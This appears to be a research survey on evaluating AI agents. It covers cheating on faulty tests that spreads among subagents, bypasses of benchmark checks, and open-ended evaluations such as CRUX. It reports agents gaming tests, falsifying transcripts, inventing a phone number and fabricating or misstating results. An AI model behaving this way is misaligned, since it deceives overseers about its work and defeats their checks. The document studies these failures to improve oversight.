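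Even in teams whose record was still empty, where agents had no bad example to follow, 33% cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

In a run with many subagents, if one stores old totals in a payroll report and the shared progress file lists the report as accepted, the others may cheat the same way. If the overseer finds the cheat, marking it as rejected may not be enough. It would be safer to remove the code from the shared record and give the unfinished work to fresh subagents. In the experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over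 with only written notes, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record.

Warnings also reduced cheating. When nobody objected, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. But when the record already contained an accepted cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning. The choice of model made a larger difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

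The experiments show how cheating can spread, but not how often it will start in ordinary work. Every problem was a programming task with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

### Checks that fail in different ways

A second check may catch a trick that gets past the first. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a benchmark of 20 large software tasks. Each task would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, and agents get 2 to 10 hours. The tasks include rewriting Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, in another programming language and building a working copy of the chat service Slack.

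The benchmark has six kinds of check, and each task uses those that suit it:

- large sets of ordinary tests;
- comparison with the behavior of an existing program;
- speed requirements that apply once the results are correct;
- repeat runs on inputs that the agent has not seen;
- searches for forbidden shortcuts;
- for some products, an AI agent that opens the finished program and uses it.

A task with both program tests and a review by an AI agent gets the lower of the two scores. The researchers also had an agent look in advance for ways to cheat their checks, then fixed any weakness it found.

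The study covered 1,300 runs across 13 pairings of model and agent program. No pairing succeeded in more than 30% of its runs. Agents tried a shortcut in 13.8% of runs, and in 10.2% they submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the checks. None of these 132 submissions earned any credit. Among the models with the most runs, the rate of submitted bypasses ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26% for GPT-5.5.

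That zero includes only the bypasses the researchers found. They used a model to examine the transcripts and the checks' output, so a cheat that left no trace there would have counted as a success. Desai and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. Agents have also falsified transcripts, so the harness should keep its logs where the agent cannot reach them.

### Work that has no test

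More checks do not solve the problem if nobody can specify the right result. For such work, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues recommend open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an agent one or a few long, messy tasks, often on live services, and study in detail what it does (*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being measured, such as CAPTCHAs. The team has set up a project, CRUX, to run these evaluations regularly.

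In the first CRUX evaluation, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, write a privacy policy and submit everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and most of the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied. People intervened five times, once because the agent failed to find login details it had already received.

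A score would have recorded a published app and one avoidable intervention. By reading the logs and inspecting the app, the researchers also learned that:

- the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for one;
- the app's sound switch did nothing;
- the picture advertising the app had visible formatting errors;
- the agent had cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3 without prompting, by giving status checks to subagents and keeping shorter notes.

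The agent did not control Apple's approval, but Apple's review missed the false phone number and the defects. An outside result can therefore be authentic and still measure quality poorly.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues set a harder task in the second CRUX study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent using Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and a $3,000 budget for model use. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agent's results as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

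The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers found no significant reward hacking, and the agents supplied code to reproduce their results. Subagents made up or misrepresented results in five cases, but the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught all five.

The papers failed because the agents showed poor judgment. They abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests on artificial or handpicked data. When AI reviewers pointed out serious weaknesses, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing direction. One lenient review tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

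A count of completed steps would have risen steadily in both runs, although neither made much progress on the research question. Another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, had similar problems. But the study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred the approaches they had taken themselves.

### Verifiable and open-ended work

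Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One possible reason, from the first CRUX paper, is that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on. If this gap is growing, a count of verified work will increasingly measure the part of a job that agents do best and little of the rest.

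There is good evidence of a gap, including METR's November results. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to scientific papers, using research directions from scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 results met all the scientists' conditions. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work the agent had not done or gave numbers that its own records contradicted.

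But verifiability may not separate easy tasks from hard ones. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that method's improvement, even though the improvement was measurable and gave the agents a clear target. They may have lacked a new idea. According to OpenAI figures relayed by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference, the running of trained models. Coding is usually easier to test than research, though short research tasks may be easy to test too.

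There is less evidence that the gap is growing. To show that, researchers would need to give successive models comparable open-ended tasks and see whether the models improve more slowly on these than on verifiable tasks. The CRUX team plans to repeat its evaluations with better models, which could provide such evidence.

### What the remedies cost and miss

Hidden tests can expose work that passes only the visible ones. In the database job, the overseer could easily give the agent nine months of old figures and withhold the other three. But agents need feedback to do good work. When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the models also lost some of their legitimate success on the original benchmark. SWE-Marathon mostly avoids this problem by letting agents run ordinary tests while they work and saving stricter ones for the final score.

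Hidden tests cover only some of the ways a program might fail, and each verdict the harness returns gives the agent information about those tests. Showing the agent more tests doesn't reliably fix the problem. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database program but rose by 25 points on the compiler.

Expert review can assess qualities that no test covers, but it takes days for a research paper, and experts often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at a leading AI conference in which two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Experts may also misjudge ideas that nobody has carried out yet. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes tests of 2024 and 2025 models in which reviewers found AI-written research ideas more novel than those of human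 researchers, but that advantage disappeared once experts had carried out both sets. Experts should therefore judge finished work where possible, and two of them should grade it separately.

Reviewing a sample saves time when a job has many similar parts, such as 200 reports. It works less well for a single argument, because one bad choice of data can invalidate a whole paper, and a reviewer who reads only a few pages may miss it.

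Combining several imperfect measures helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three checks misses 20% of fakes. If their errors are independent, 0.8% of fakes will get past all three, but if they share a blind spot, as many as 20% could. Extra LLM judges may well share a blind spot, as they did in Dooskin's tests. A test, a speed measurement and an attempt to use the product are more likely to fail in different ways.

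Requiring work to pass every check also rejects more good work. If each of the three checks wrongly rejects 5% of sound work and their errors are independent, together they will reject about 14% of it. Costs can also be high, since a single SWE-Marathon run can cost hundreds of dollars and a full set costs tens of thousands.

The remaining option is to break an open-ended goal into parts that someone can test. Welleck asked each scientist for the conditions that a follow-up paper must meet, which made it possible to grade research with no known answer. This takes an expert's time before the run, and the conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient. For example, a list of steps such as "review the literature" and "provide code that reproduces the results" would have given the rejected CRUX papers substantial partial credit. Each condition also becomes a target. At least one criterion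 should therefore concern the whole result, such as whether the paper answers its research question, and an expert will usually have to judge that criterion.
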